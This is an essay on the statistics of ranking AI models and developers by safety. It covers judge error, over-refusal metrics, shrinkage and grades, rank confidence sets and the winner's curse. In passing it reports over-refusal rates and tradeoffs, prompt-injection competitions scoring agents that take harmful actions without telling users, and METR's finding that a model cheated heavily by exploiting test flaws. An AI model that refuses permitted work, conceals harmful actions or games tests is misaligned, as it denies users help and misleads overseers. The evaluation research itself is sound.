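An evaluator can avoid choosing a cut-off by measuring how much effort an attack takes. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a study of defences for an AI email assistant, counted how many attempts each team made before its first success. The averages for three defences were 89, 159 and 506, and their order was the same at all four difficulty levels. The averages include only teams that eventually succeeded, so a defence that nobody broke would have no average.

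FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much it would cost to break a model's safeguards reliably. The costs for four models differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, so breaking either one reliably would cost at least an estimated $14,000, but the test can't show which would cost more.

### How harmful an answer must be, and who decides

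In the first section, developer A ranked first when every failure counted, and developer B ranked first when only severe failures did. Most evaluators use AI judges to decide which failures count, and using a different judge can affect the ranking in a similar way to moving the threshold.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Failure rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. An AI judge scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on concealment and sometimes other criteria, and each score had to be above 7 for the attack to count.

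An agent that carried out the harmful action but told the user could therefore count as safe. This makes sense if the user can undo the damage, but less so if the agent has already sent the money. The researchers took the cut-off of 7 from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A lower cut-off would count more attacks as successes, especially against models whose messages often scored just below 7.

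Dziemian and colleagues rank models by the share of all attempts that succeeded. Ranking them by the share of submitted attempts that succeeded could also change the order if participants were choosier about what they submitted against some models than against others. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of those, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of all attempts or 12.8% of submissions (calculated from the totals).

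*Video-SafetyBench* (2025), a test of models that answer questions about videos, justifies its cut-off with human judgements of 1,132 answers. Its makers chose the harmfulness score that best separated the answers people called safe from those they called unsafe, then checked it on answers left out of the calculation. Other people might still have drawn the line elsewhere.

Two judges can find very different failure rates in the same answers. *MUSE* (2026), a paper on a platform for safety tests, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as judges of 190 answers. GPT-4o classed 12.1% as full compliance with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 only 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o classed the answer as full compliance and GPT-5.2 did not.

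Such a gap need not change the order of the models, but it can if a judge makes different mistakes about different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

expected measured rate = *TPR* × *α* + *FPR* × (1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the true failure rate, *TPR* is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *FPR* is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

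With the same error rates, the judge could reverse the true order. If the first system really failed 55% of the time and the second 45%, the measured rates would be 49% and 57%. The worse system would rank first, and running more tests would make evaluators more confident in the wrong order.

These numbers are invented, but judges do make different errors for different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two widely used judges on 5.27 million answers and found that how much they disagreed varied substantially between models. Neither finding shows how many places a model would gain or lose in a ranking. In the studies from the first section that did measure this, most models kept their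 order. An evaluator can check for the problem by having people mark a sample of each model's answers and publishing the judge's error rates for each model.

Safety tests sometimes include prompts that a model is allowed to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined ten prompts about politics that another study had treated as harmful. They found that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered those two helpfully would have looked less safe than one that refused.

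### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, is a balancing measure for tests such as AILuminate, which a model could pass by refusing everything.

Anthropic reports how models working as coding agents respond to 61 prompts that ask for malicious help and 61 that are sensitive but permitted. Each prompt runs ten times.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed | Average |
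|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 91.96% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 94.95% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | 94.62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | 94.41% |

Sonnet 5 ranks first on malicious requests but last on the average (calculated from the other two columns). It would rank ahead of Mythos 5 only if an evaluator gave each percentage point of malicious refusals at least 3.8 times the weight of a point of permitted completions. That would be reasonable if the malicious requests could lead to deaths, but harder to defend for minor misuse. The other three models are so close that their order means little. For example, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by about three runs out of 610 on malicious requests.

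A model can become stricter without becoming less helpful. In the earlier card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic added instructions and reminders to the prompts of four models. All four then refused more malicious requests and completed more permitted ones. For Opus 4.5, the refusal rate rose from 77.80% to 97.35% and the completion rate from 93.07% to 96.52%.

Ranking models by how often they refuse can be misleading. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, also uses Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses everything gets 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate in the test but a J close to 0, so it barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but had a higher J.

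J has a weakness too, because it treats answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one as equally bad. A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and no harmless ones has a J of 0.60. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones has a lower J, 0.55, but most people would prefer the second model if the harmful requests were for help with a deadly virus.

Researchers disagree about whether safer models generally refuse more harmless requests (over-refusal). *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a strong correlation between safety scores and over-refusal (rho = 0.84). *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests among 21 models, whose over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. The second study included several models that almost never complied with harmful requests, whatever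 their over-refusal rate, which may explain part of the difference. The studies also used different questions.

The choice of harmless questions can greatly change the results of an over-refusal test. When *SSP-Bench* replaced existing over-refusal tests with newly generated questions, models moved an average of 2.65 places in the ranking, and at least one moved seven. On average, models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities, so an evaluator could make over-refusal look common or rare by choosing the topics.

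Models from the same country can fail in opposite ways, by refusing harmless requests or complying with harmful ones. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test of national security and public safety risks in South Korea, the Korean model Solar Open rarely complied with harmful requests but refused about 19% of harmless ones, more than any other model. Three other Korean models refused few harmless requests but complied with harmful ones more often than the median model. No model kept both harmful compliance below 15% and over-refusal below 2%.

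A test can also count the same refusal as a failure or a success, depending on its scoring rule. *MemRiskBench* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks, counts refusals as failures by default, although refusing is the safe response in two of its risk categories. It also reports a second set of scores that gives credit for those refusals, so readers can check whether a model's rank depends on how refusals are scored.

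### One model, three results

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, showed how much one scoring rule can change a result. It measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon measures capability, not safety.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. The result depends on how METR counts those attempts:

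| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The highest figure is far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks. At 11.3 hours, Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Counting cheating as success would make Sol's result about 24 times as high.

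Each rule is defensible, because a model that cheats on a task has not shown whether it can do it. Someone worried about what a model could do if it stopped cheating might find the usual rule too reassuring. METR relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models.

The cheating is itself a safety result, but a ranking by the least detected cheating could put a model first either because it was honest or because it was better at avoiding detection. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide it.

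### Safety scores and general capability

A high safety score may also reflect general capability more than any work on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with a single score that combined their results on capability benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked the capability score. The paper's title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

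The link between capability and safety scores depended on the subject. Scores for truthfulness and for resistance to fixed sets of attacks rose strongly with capability. Scores for bias and for resistance to attacks that adapt to the model were much more weakly linked to it. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and on the risk of helping to make weapons.

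Later competitions also found that capability poorly predicted resistance to human attackers. Dziemian and colleagues report a weak correlation between the two, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to attack. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, more capable models were somewhat more robust overall, with large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different failure rates. Capability can't explain that difference, so comparing them reveals more about their safety than comparing a strong model with a weak one would.

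The order of Anthropic's models depends on the test and the safeguards. According to Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5, the model does worse on alignment than the company's more capable recent Opus and Mythos models. But when Anthropic attacked browser-using agents that had no safeguards, 0.93% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, 3.70% against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. With the company's strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded against any of the three.

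An evaluator can adjust for capability by ranking models on how far their safety scores are above or below what their capability predicts, much as Wilson and colleagues did with the complexity of hospitals. If the predicted safety score is 50 plus half the capability score, a model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 90 does exactly as well as predicted. A model with a capability of 60 and a safety score of 85 is 5 points above its predicted 80. The adjustment therefore puts the second model ahead of the first, even though the first has the higher safety score.

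As with peer groups, the adjusted ranking helps identify developers that do better than expected, but customers need the unadjusted scores. If more capable models do worse on a test, as with weapons risk, adjusting for capability would also improve their ranking even though they are more dangerous.

Comparing only models of similar capability has the same drawback, and it also requires a trustworthy measure of capability. If an evaluator grouped models by time horizon, Sol would be in the same group as Claude Opus 4.6 under METR's usual rule, but far from it if cheating counted as success.

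## Employers graded on discrimination: reporting ranks only as far as the data support them

An ordinary ranking gives every entrant its own place, even when two entrants differ by less than the error in the test. An evaluator can instead rank entrants only where the data support an order and leave the rest tied. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) did this for 97 large, named American employers, grading them on how they treat job applicants with distinctively Black names. A bad grade can damage a company, so a wrong order can do harm, as it can when ranking AI developers.

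### The experiment

Kline and colleagues started from the 2018 Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, and chose 108 that advertised enough entry-level jobs in different places. Between October 2019 and April 2021 they sent about 84,000 fictitious applications to 11,000 jobs. They aimed for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and four pairs of applications per job. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. They assigned work histories at random and recorded whether the employer tried to contact each applicant within 30 days.

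Before grading, the researchers dropped 11 companies that had contacted fewer than 3% of applicants or had fewer than 40 jobs in the sample. The other 97 received 78,910 applications for 10,453 jobs. On average, these companies contacted 25.6% of applicants with white names and 23.6% of those with Black names.

The measure of discrimination was the proportional gap between the two contact rates:

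*θ* = ln(contact rate for white names) − ln(contact rate for Black names)

A value of 0.10 means a company contacted applicants with white names roughly 10% more often. The average gap was 0.095, but the average standard error was 0.104, so the error for a typical company was about as large as the gap. 21 companies appeared to favour Black names, but a statistical test showed that chance could easily explain all 21 results.

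### Shrinking the noisy estimates

AutoNation, a car dealer, had the largest measured gap, 0.43, with a standard error of 0.13. Genuine Parts, which owns the Napa car-parts shops, had a gap of 0.33 and a standard error of only 0.07. A very high estimate with a large error probably owes something to bad luck, so statisticians pull it towards the average. This is shrinkage, and its simplest form is:

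shrunk estimate = *m* + *V*/(*V* + *s*²) × (estimate − *m*)

Here *m* is the average across companies, *V* is the variance of the real differences between them, and *s* is the company's standard error. Suppose *m* is 0.09 and the real differences have a standard deviation of 0.07. An estimate of 0.29 with a standard error of 0.07 keeps half of its distance from the average and becomes 0.19. With a standard error of 0.14, it keeps a fifth and becomes 0.13.

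Kline and colleagues used a more flexible version, called empirical Bayes. They estimated how the real gaps are distributed across companies by finding the distribution that would produce the observed results once sampling error is added. They then used Bayes' rule to combine that distribution with each company's own result. Companies with noisier estimates tended to have larger gaps, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average for companies with similarly noisy estimates. The adjusted estimates were 0.25 for Genuine Parts and 0.23 for AutoNation, which reversed their order.

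Shrinkage can also produce results a company would find hard to accept. State Farm, an insurer, contacted 5% of applicants with white names and 8% of those with Black names. Its estimated gap of −0.54 (standard error 0.44) was the lowest of all 97 companies, but after shrinkage it was +0.16, the 15th worst. The model assumes that no company prefers Black names and that companies with noisy estimates tend to have large gaps. Both assumptions fit the data as a whole, but State Farm could fairly object that its rank reflects other companies' results more than its own. Readers can see how little the experiment found out about State Farm from its 95% credible interval, which runs from 0.01 to 0.34 and contains the real gap with 95% probability if the model is right.

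### Deciding when to order two companies

The next step is to calculate, for every pair of companies, the probability *π* that one discriminates more than the other. Kline and colleagues treat each pair as a bet. Putting two companies in the right order earns *λ*, putting them in the wrong order costs 1, and calling a tie earns nothing. The expected payoff from ordering them is *λπ* − (1 − *π*), which is positive when

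*π* > 1/(1 + *λ*)

If *λ* is 1, any probability above 50% is enough to rank one employer above another. The researchers chose 0.25, which counts a wrong ranking four times as heavily as a correct one, so ranking a single pair requires 80% certainty.

Applying this rule to one pair at a time can produce contradictions. Suppose the first company is worse than the second with 76% probability, the second is worse than the third with 76%, and the first is worse than the third with 92%. The rule ties the first with the second and the second with the third, but separates the first from the third. The researchers therefore used a computer to search for the set of grades with the best total payoff over all 4,656 pairs. The best grading of these three companies uses two grades, with the middle company sharing a grade with either neighbour.

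The researchers produced two report cards with the same *λ*. The first used only the companies' own results and the general distribution, while the second also used each company's industry.

| Grade | Companies, without industry | Companies, with industry |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 2 | 9 |
| Second worst | no such grade | 17 |
| Middle | 81 | 60 |
| Best | 14 | 11 |

The average gap in the worst grade was 24% on the report card that left out industry and 23% on the one that used it. In the best grade, it was 3% on both. The method doesn't guarantee such a difference, because the grades depend only on the companies' order. If all 97 companies had discriminated heavily, some could still have earned the best grade. The report card therefore also shows each company's estimated gap and its credible interval.

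The number of grades depends on how much certainty the evaluator demands:

| Certainty needed to order a pair | *λ* | Grades without industry | Grades with industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| 91% | 0.10 | 3 | 2 |
| 87% | 0.15 | 3 | 3 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 3 | 4 |
| 71% | 0.40 | 5 | 7 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 97 | 97 |

If each company gets its own rank, the researchers expect 27% of all pairs to be in the wrong order when industry is left out of the model and 20% when it is included. Grouping companies into grades lowers these rates to 3.9% and 5.6%. The rates are low partly because most pairs on the first report card are ties, which can't be in the wrong order. Among the pairs that the grades put in order, about 14% are probably wrong without industry and 10% with it (calculated from the published error rates between grades). In simulations, the method's error estimates were also slightly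 too low. The same bias in the real data would raise the 5.6% to 6.7%.

Coarse grades also discard information. The estimated Kendall's tau between the published order and the true one is 0.46 with 97 separate ranks and 0.21 with three grades. Kline and colleagues therefore list the companies within each grade in their most likely order, for readers who want a full ranking.

No value of *λ* is neutral, but the researchers offer one way to choose it based on how much readers already know. Suppose everyone follows the grades, and when two companies have the same grade, a share *q* of readers would choose correctly between them and the rest would guess. The best *λ* is then (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*). If 60% of readers would choose correctly, the best *λ* is 0.25. If all readers would guess, it is 1, and a complete ranking serves them best.

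This argument covers only readers' losses. On that basis it seems to favour publishing a full ranking of developers, since few buyers of AI models could say which of two similar developers is safer. But a developer wrongly placed below a rival also loses, and the people who suffer most from a wrong choice of chatbot may be third parties who never saw the ranking.

### What industry adds, and whom it hurts

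For the second report card, Kline and colleagues grouped the companies into 19 industries and graded each company using its industry as well as its own results. Industry accounted for about two-thirds of the real variation in discrimination. Including it raised the estimated tau between the grades and the true order from 0.21 to 0.46.

The second report card was more accurate overall, but some companies fared worse on it. Disney contacted slightly more applicants with Black names than with white names (estimate −0.12, standard error 0.24) and got the middle grade when judged only on its own results. It fell to the worst grade once its industry was taken into account, because most of its jobs in the sample were in shops, an industry with large gaps. CarMax, a used-car dealer, contacted 14% of each group but moved from 32nd worst to sixth worst. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of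 shrinkage may worsen predictions for companies that are unusual for their industry.

The report card uses peers as evidence about a company, so a company looks worse if its peers behave badly. Medicare's peer groups have the opposite effect, because Medicare compares each hospital with its peers, and a hospital looks better if they do badly. If other open-weight AI developers failed many tests, a small open-weight developer with few test results would look worse under the report card's method and better under Medicare's.

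The grades also depend on how industries are defined. An earlier version of the report card, by Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), used older industry codes and put five companies in the worst grade. The final version used the same applications and put nine there. The earlier version also included a grading method that gave a larger penalty for ranking two companies in the wrong order when they were further apart. Mixing up two similar companies then carried almost no penalty, so this method produced six grades when industry was ignored and eight when it was taken into account.

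The best grade was fairly stable. Of the 16 companies that received it on at least one of the two final report cards, nine received it on both (counted from the published table). Both companies with the worst grade on the report card without industry also received the worst grade on the one with industry.

An earlier paper, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), used the same experiment to identify which companies discriminate at all. It found 23, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%. A newspaper could therefore have reported two, five, nine or 23 offenders, and each number would have had a respectable statistical method behind it. The first three numbers count companies that are worse than others, while the 23 are companies whose gap is above zero, so a company can be among the 23 and still have a middling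 grade.

### Rank confidence sets

Grades balance the harm from mistakes against the value of an order. A rank confidence set instead gives each entrant a range of ranks with a stated level of confidence. The economists Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed a widely used method for constructing these sets and applied it to neighbourhoods and to countries' school results. *csranks* (2024) presents a package that implements the method in the statistical language R.

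Suppose five AI systems each face 1,000 tests:

| System | Violation rate | Distance from P, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0% | |
| Q | 2.4% | 0.6 |
| R | 2.9% | 1.3 |
| S | 4.0% | 2.6 |
| T | 7.0% | 5.4 |

To find P's range, the evaluator compares P with each of the other four systems. Making four comparisons increases the chance that at least one shows a difference by luck, so the usual threshold of about 2 standard errors is too low. A simple correction raises it to about 2.5. P is then clearly better than S and T but not clearly different from Q or R. Its rank confidence set is first, second or third, because no system is clearly better than P and two are clearly worse.

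*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes this kind of set, for one model's rank, from sets that must hold for all models at once. The second kind needs a higher threshold because it involves more comparisons. Five systems make ten pairs, for which the same simple correction gives a threshold of about 2.8 standard errors. P's lead over S falls below that, and each of the first four systems could rank anywhere from first to fourth. The evaluator can still say that T is last. Anyone publishing the whole table needs these wider sets, though a developer checking only its own position can use the narrower one.

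Rank confidence sets also correct a weakness in Arena's method, which gives only the best rank each model could hold. They give the worst possible rank too. In the earlier example, X could be first or second, Y anywhere from first to third, and Z second or third, so readers can see that the data don't separate Y from Z.

More tests would narrow the sets, but slowly. If the violation rates stayed the same, P and Q would each need about 17,000 tests before their difference passed the bar of 2.5. This assumes that the systems' results are independent. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) points out that the results of models answering the same questions tend to be correlated, because the models share each question's difficulty. Comparing two systems question by question removes the shared part of the error and can separate them with fewer tests.

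### The probability of being in the top group

A confidence set does not distinguish likely ranks from barely possible ones. P could be third, but it is more likely to be first. If the evaluator has no prior reason to favour any system, P has about a 69% chance of being the best of the five, Q 25% and R 6%. The chance of belonging to the best two is about 94% for P, 77% for Q, and a little over a quarter for R. (These figures and the grades below are calculated from the violation rates, with a normal approximation.)

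The next table shows what each method would report from the same 5,000 test results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | P, Q, R, S, T |
| Grades, 80% certainty needed | P and Q; then R; then S; then T |
| Grades, 91% certainty needed | P, Q and R; then S; then T |
| Rank confidence sets for all five at once, 95% | T is fifth; the others are first to fourth |

In *Invidious Comparisons*, Gu and Koenker (2020) studied how to select a top group and applied their methods to US kidney dialysis centres. They criticise the "league table mentality", their term for the urge to rank things in a single order when they differ in many ways. An evaluator who still has to pick a "most meritorious" group can, as they do, limit the expected share of wrong selections. P has about a 6% chance of not being in the best two and Q about 23%, an average of about 14%. The evaluator can therefore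 name both systems under a 20% limit, but only P under a 10% limit, which leaves the second place empty.

This is a better basis for the size of a top group than a round number, because a rule such as "the best tenth" always selects a tenth, whether or not the data can identify that many top performers. Kline and colleagues extended the approach from two groups to as many grades as the data support.

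### Whether a ranking is worth making

In a 1996 paper on league tables of schools and hospitals, the statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter warned that such tables often claim more than the data can support, and argued for showing the uncertainty in every rank. Later work on hospitals summarised the problem in a single number, rankability, which is the share of the observed variation that reflects real differences:

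rankability = *V*/(*V* + typical *s*²)

The symbols mean the same as in the shrinkage formula. At 0, all the differences come from chance. At 1, none do.

The formula does not specify how to calculate the typical error. For the 97 employers, the standard deviation of the real gaps is about 0.069. Rankability is about 23% using the average squared standard error and about 43% using the median (both figures are calculated from the published table). They differ because a few companies, such as State Farm, have very large errors that raise the average but not the median. Either way, chance accounts for more than half of the variation, which helps to explain why Kline and colleagues left so many companies tied.

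Rankability can be high even when it is unclear which system is best. For the five AI systems it is about 91%, mostly because T is so much worse than the others. Without T it falls to about 63%. Adding one terrible system to a leaderboard can therefore make the whole ranking look more reliable without showing which of the leaders is best. The probability of first place is a better basis for naming a winner.

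### Uses on AI models

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 adapt these methods to language models. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* allows each model's strength, and therefore its range of ranks, to vary with the prompt. A safety evaluator could use this method to report that a model is clearly among the best at refusing requests for weapons but could rank anywhere from second to ninth on privacy.

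*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) builds rank confidence sets for all the models in a comparison at once. The guarantee covers all the sets together because a set can miss a model's true rank only if at least one of the underlying pairwise intervals misses the true difference between two models. Human judgements of safety are expensive, so a method that needs fewer of them would be useful.

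A public leaderboard has a further problem because its operator keeps adding results. An ordinary 95% guarantee applies to one look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance. An operator who checks after every batch has many chances to mistake noise for a lead. *Rank Confidence Sequences* offers ranges that stay valid however often someone checks. It tests them on 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and six benchmarks, the smallest with 817 questions on truthfulness and the largest with 14,042 on general knowledge.

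Many safety tests are much smaller. Anthropic's repeated attacks on coding agents used 40 scenarios, and the usual formulas for standard errors work poorly with so few, especially when failures are rare. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) describes a general method whose stated confidence holds even for small samples, though the ranges of ranks it gives would probably be wide.

### Ranking under every defensible rule

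These tools deal with sampling error, but they can't settle a disagreement about the rule. For example, CVS, a pharmacy chain, contacted about 5% of applicants with white names and 4% of those with Black names, while Pizza Hut contacted 42% and 36%. In percentage points, Pizza Hut's gap is about six times as large. In proportion to the contact rates, CVS's measured gap is more than twice Pizza Hut's (0.34 against 0.14). Kline and colleagues chose the proportional measure because a company that contacts few people can only have a small gap in percentage points. But if the same Black jobseekers applied to both companies, they would miss out on more replies because of Pizza Hut's gap.

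An evaluator can handle this kind of disagreement by showing how much depends on it:

1. Before seeing the results, list the thresholds, comparison groups and weights that a competent evaluator could defend, with a reason for each.
2. Rank the entrants under every combination of these choices.
3. Report how often each entrant is in the top set, and which rules exclude it.
4. Repeat the exercise on resampled test results, so that the shares also reflect sampling error.

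Take four hypothetical developers, each with 1,000 tests. H and J have closed models, while K and L release their weights.

| Developer | Peer group | All failures | Moderate or grave | Grave only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | Closed | 30 | 20 | 9 |
| J | Closed | 40 | 18 | 4 |
| K | Open | 50 | 24 | 6 |
| L | Open | 90 | 60 | 20 |

If the evaluator can defend all three thresholds, and can defend ranking developers either by their number of failures or by that number divided by their peer group's average, there are six defensible rankings.

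| Developer | Times first | Times in the best two |
|---|---|---|
| H | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| J | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| K | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| L | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

K ranks first most often, but J ranks in the top two most often. J has fewer failures than K at every threshold, so K ranks first only when the evaluator compares developers with their peers. L is never in the top two under any of these rules.

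"Five of six" means that J does well under five of the six rules on a particular list. The shares are not probabilities, and changing the list can change them. Adding three more thresholds close to "all failures", for example, would help H without adding much information. The evaluator therefore has to set the list before seeing the results, and should publish every ranking, not only the totals. Removing rules that don't fit the purpose also helps. A customer who would bear the failures has no use for the peer comparison. Under the other three rankings, J is in the best two every time, H twice and K once.

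The last step, resampling, helps evaluators avoid drawing overly firm conclusions from small numbers. J and K differ by two grave failures in 1,000 tests each, or about 0.6 standard errors, so K would have fewer grave failures than J in many resampled sets. An evaluator who skipped this step would rank J and K on grave failures as confidently as J and L, which differ by 16.

*SafetyRepro* and the audit of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* already use parts of this procedure. When test results already exist, changing a threshold or a peer group takes little work, because the scores can be recalculated without running the models again. Changing the prompts or the number of attempts requires new tests, so an evaluator with a limited budget would have to decide which of those choices to vary.

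## Recognition, purchasing and exemptions: what each use demands of a ranking

A developer that ranks first under five of six defensible rules has a strong claim to some rewards but not to others. A newspaper that names the wrong winner can print a correction, but a regulator that exempts the wrong model from testing may learn of the mistake only after an accident.

### Four uses and their costly errors

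| Use | Most costly error | What has to stay stable |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a single winner | Naming a developer that isn't the best | First place, under every defensible rule |
| Honouring a top group | Leaving out a developer as good as those in the group, or including a much worse one | Membership of the group, whatever the order within it |
| Choosing a supplier | Buying a model that fails far more often than another in the buyer's own work | The size of the gaps between suppliers, for as long as the contract lasts |
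| Granting lighter obligations | Relaxing the checks on a dangerous model | The model's result against a fixed standard |

The Safety Index could better support an award for its top three developers than one for first place. The same three rank highest under any domain weights, but which of them comes first depends on the weights.

A buyer can tolerate a ranking that swaps two suppliers whose models fail about equally often, because choosing the wrong one makes little difference. But the buyer also needs the ranking to last, and the veterans' facilities that ranked at the top seldom stayed there. AI developers also change their products often, so a buyer with a three-year contract needs the right to test each new model.

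A rank is the wrong kind of evidence for an exemption, because the best company in a group can still fall short of what a regulator wants. The top-ranked company in the Safety Index, for example, received a C+. If a regulator wrongly refuses an exemption, the developer has to pay for some extra tests, but wrongly granting one can harm people who have no connection to the developer.

### The winner's curse

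Anyone who picks the entrant that looks best will probably overestimate it. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes this problem for both medical treatments and machine-learning models.

Suppose ten AI systems each fail 2.5% of the time, and an evaluator measures each rate with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, which takes about 1,000 tests per system. Luck makes some systems look better than they are and others worse. The lowest of ten such results is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true rate, or 0.77 points. The apparent winner therefore seems to fail about 1.7% of the time, although it is no safer than the rest. (The figures in this example and those that follow are calculated with a normal approximation.)

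The error grows with the number of entrants. It averages about 0.28 points with two equally safe systems and 1.25 with 100. It nearly disappears if one system is far safer than the others, because that system would win without luck.

How much this matters depends on the use. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the bias in the estimate for the chosen option from regret, which is the loss from not choosing the best one. In the example, all ten systems are equally safe, so the regret is zero for a buyer who only has to pick one. But an insurer who based a premium on the winner's measured rate would face about 44% more failures than expected.

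A regulator could make a worse mistake if it exempts the top-ranked system whenever that system's measured failure rate is below 2%. Each of the ten systems has only a 16% chance of measuring below 2%, but the chance that at least one of them does is 82%. The regulator would therefore probably exempt a system that doesn't meet its standard.

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again with new prompts. The luck that made it win doesn't carry over, so the second result is correct on average, and the chance of a result below 2% falls back to 16%. The evaluator should report only the second result, since averaging the two would keep half the bias. An evaluator who can't run more tests can choose the winner with half the prompts and estimate its failure rate with the other half, but this raises the standard error from 0.5 to about 0.7 points.

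Statisticians have also developed corrections that avoid a second test. The one by Zrnic and Fithian adjusts automatically to the amount of selection bias and also works for the top *k* entrants and for near-winners. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, instead add randomness to the selection. They report that their method selects almost as well as taking the top *k* and gives shorter confidence intervals than existing methods. A prize committee might still find it hard to justify this randomness to the runner-up.

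### Naming everyone who could be the best

Retesting the winner shows how good it is, but not whether another entrant is better. Subset selection deals with this by listing every entrant that the data can't distinguish from the best.

With ten systems and a standard error of 0.5 points each, the evaluator could name every system whose measured rate is within 1.8 points of the lowest. The truly best system is left out only if one of the other nine beats it by more than 1.8 points through luck. The chance of that is at most about 0.56% for each of the nine, so the group includes the best system at least 95% of the time. If all ten are equally safe, the evaluator will usually, and correctly, name all ten.

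A similar rule, applied to the five systems P to T in the previous section, would select P, Q and R with 1,000 tests per system. With 4,000 tests per system and the same failure rates, it would select only P and Q.

Subset selection suits an award-giver whose main worry is leaving out the best developer. It is less suitable if the main worry is honouring a weak one, because a developer with few test results is hard to distinguish from the best and so stays in the selected group. A developer could exploit this by allowing little testing, so the award-giver should require a minimum number of tests. Gu and Koenker's approach instead gives priority to limiting undeserving winners.

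### Who uses the rankings

There appears to be little public evidence that buyers, insurers or award-givers rely on safety rankings of AI developers. But companies seldom explain why they chose a supplier, so some may use the rankings without outsiders knowing.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told corporate technology buyers that the index's scores don't certify how safely a model works in practice. It suggested that they ask suppliers for current test results, independent tests where available, plans for handling incidents, and reasons for any change in safety commitments. Using the index to decide what to ask suppliers doesn't require a stable ranking.

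Investors have other ways to press companies about AI. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) describes how some early-moving asset owners and managers vote at shareholder meetings, set expectations for companies and talk to them directly. Shareholder proposals have covered subjects from privacy and copyright to energy use and board oversight, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (2025). The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) surveys how companies govern AI, in a project run with UNESCO. The foundation shares the data with investors to help them compare companies, but it doesn't rank AI developers by safety.

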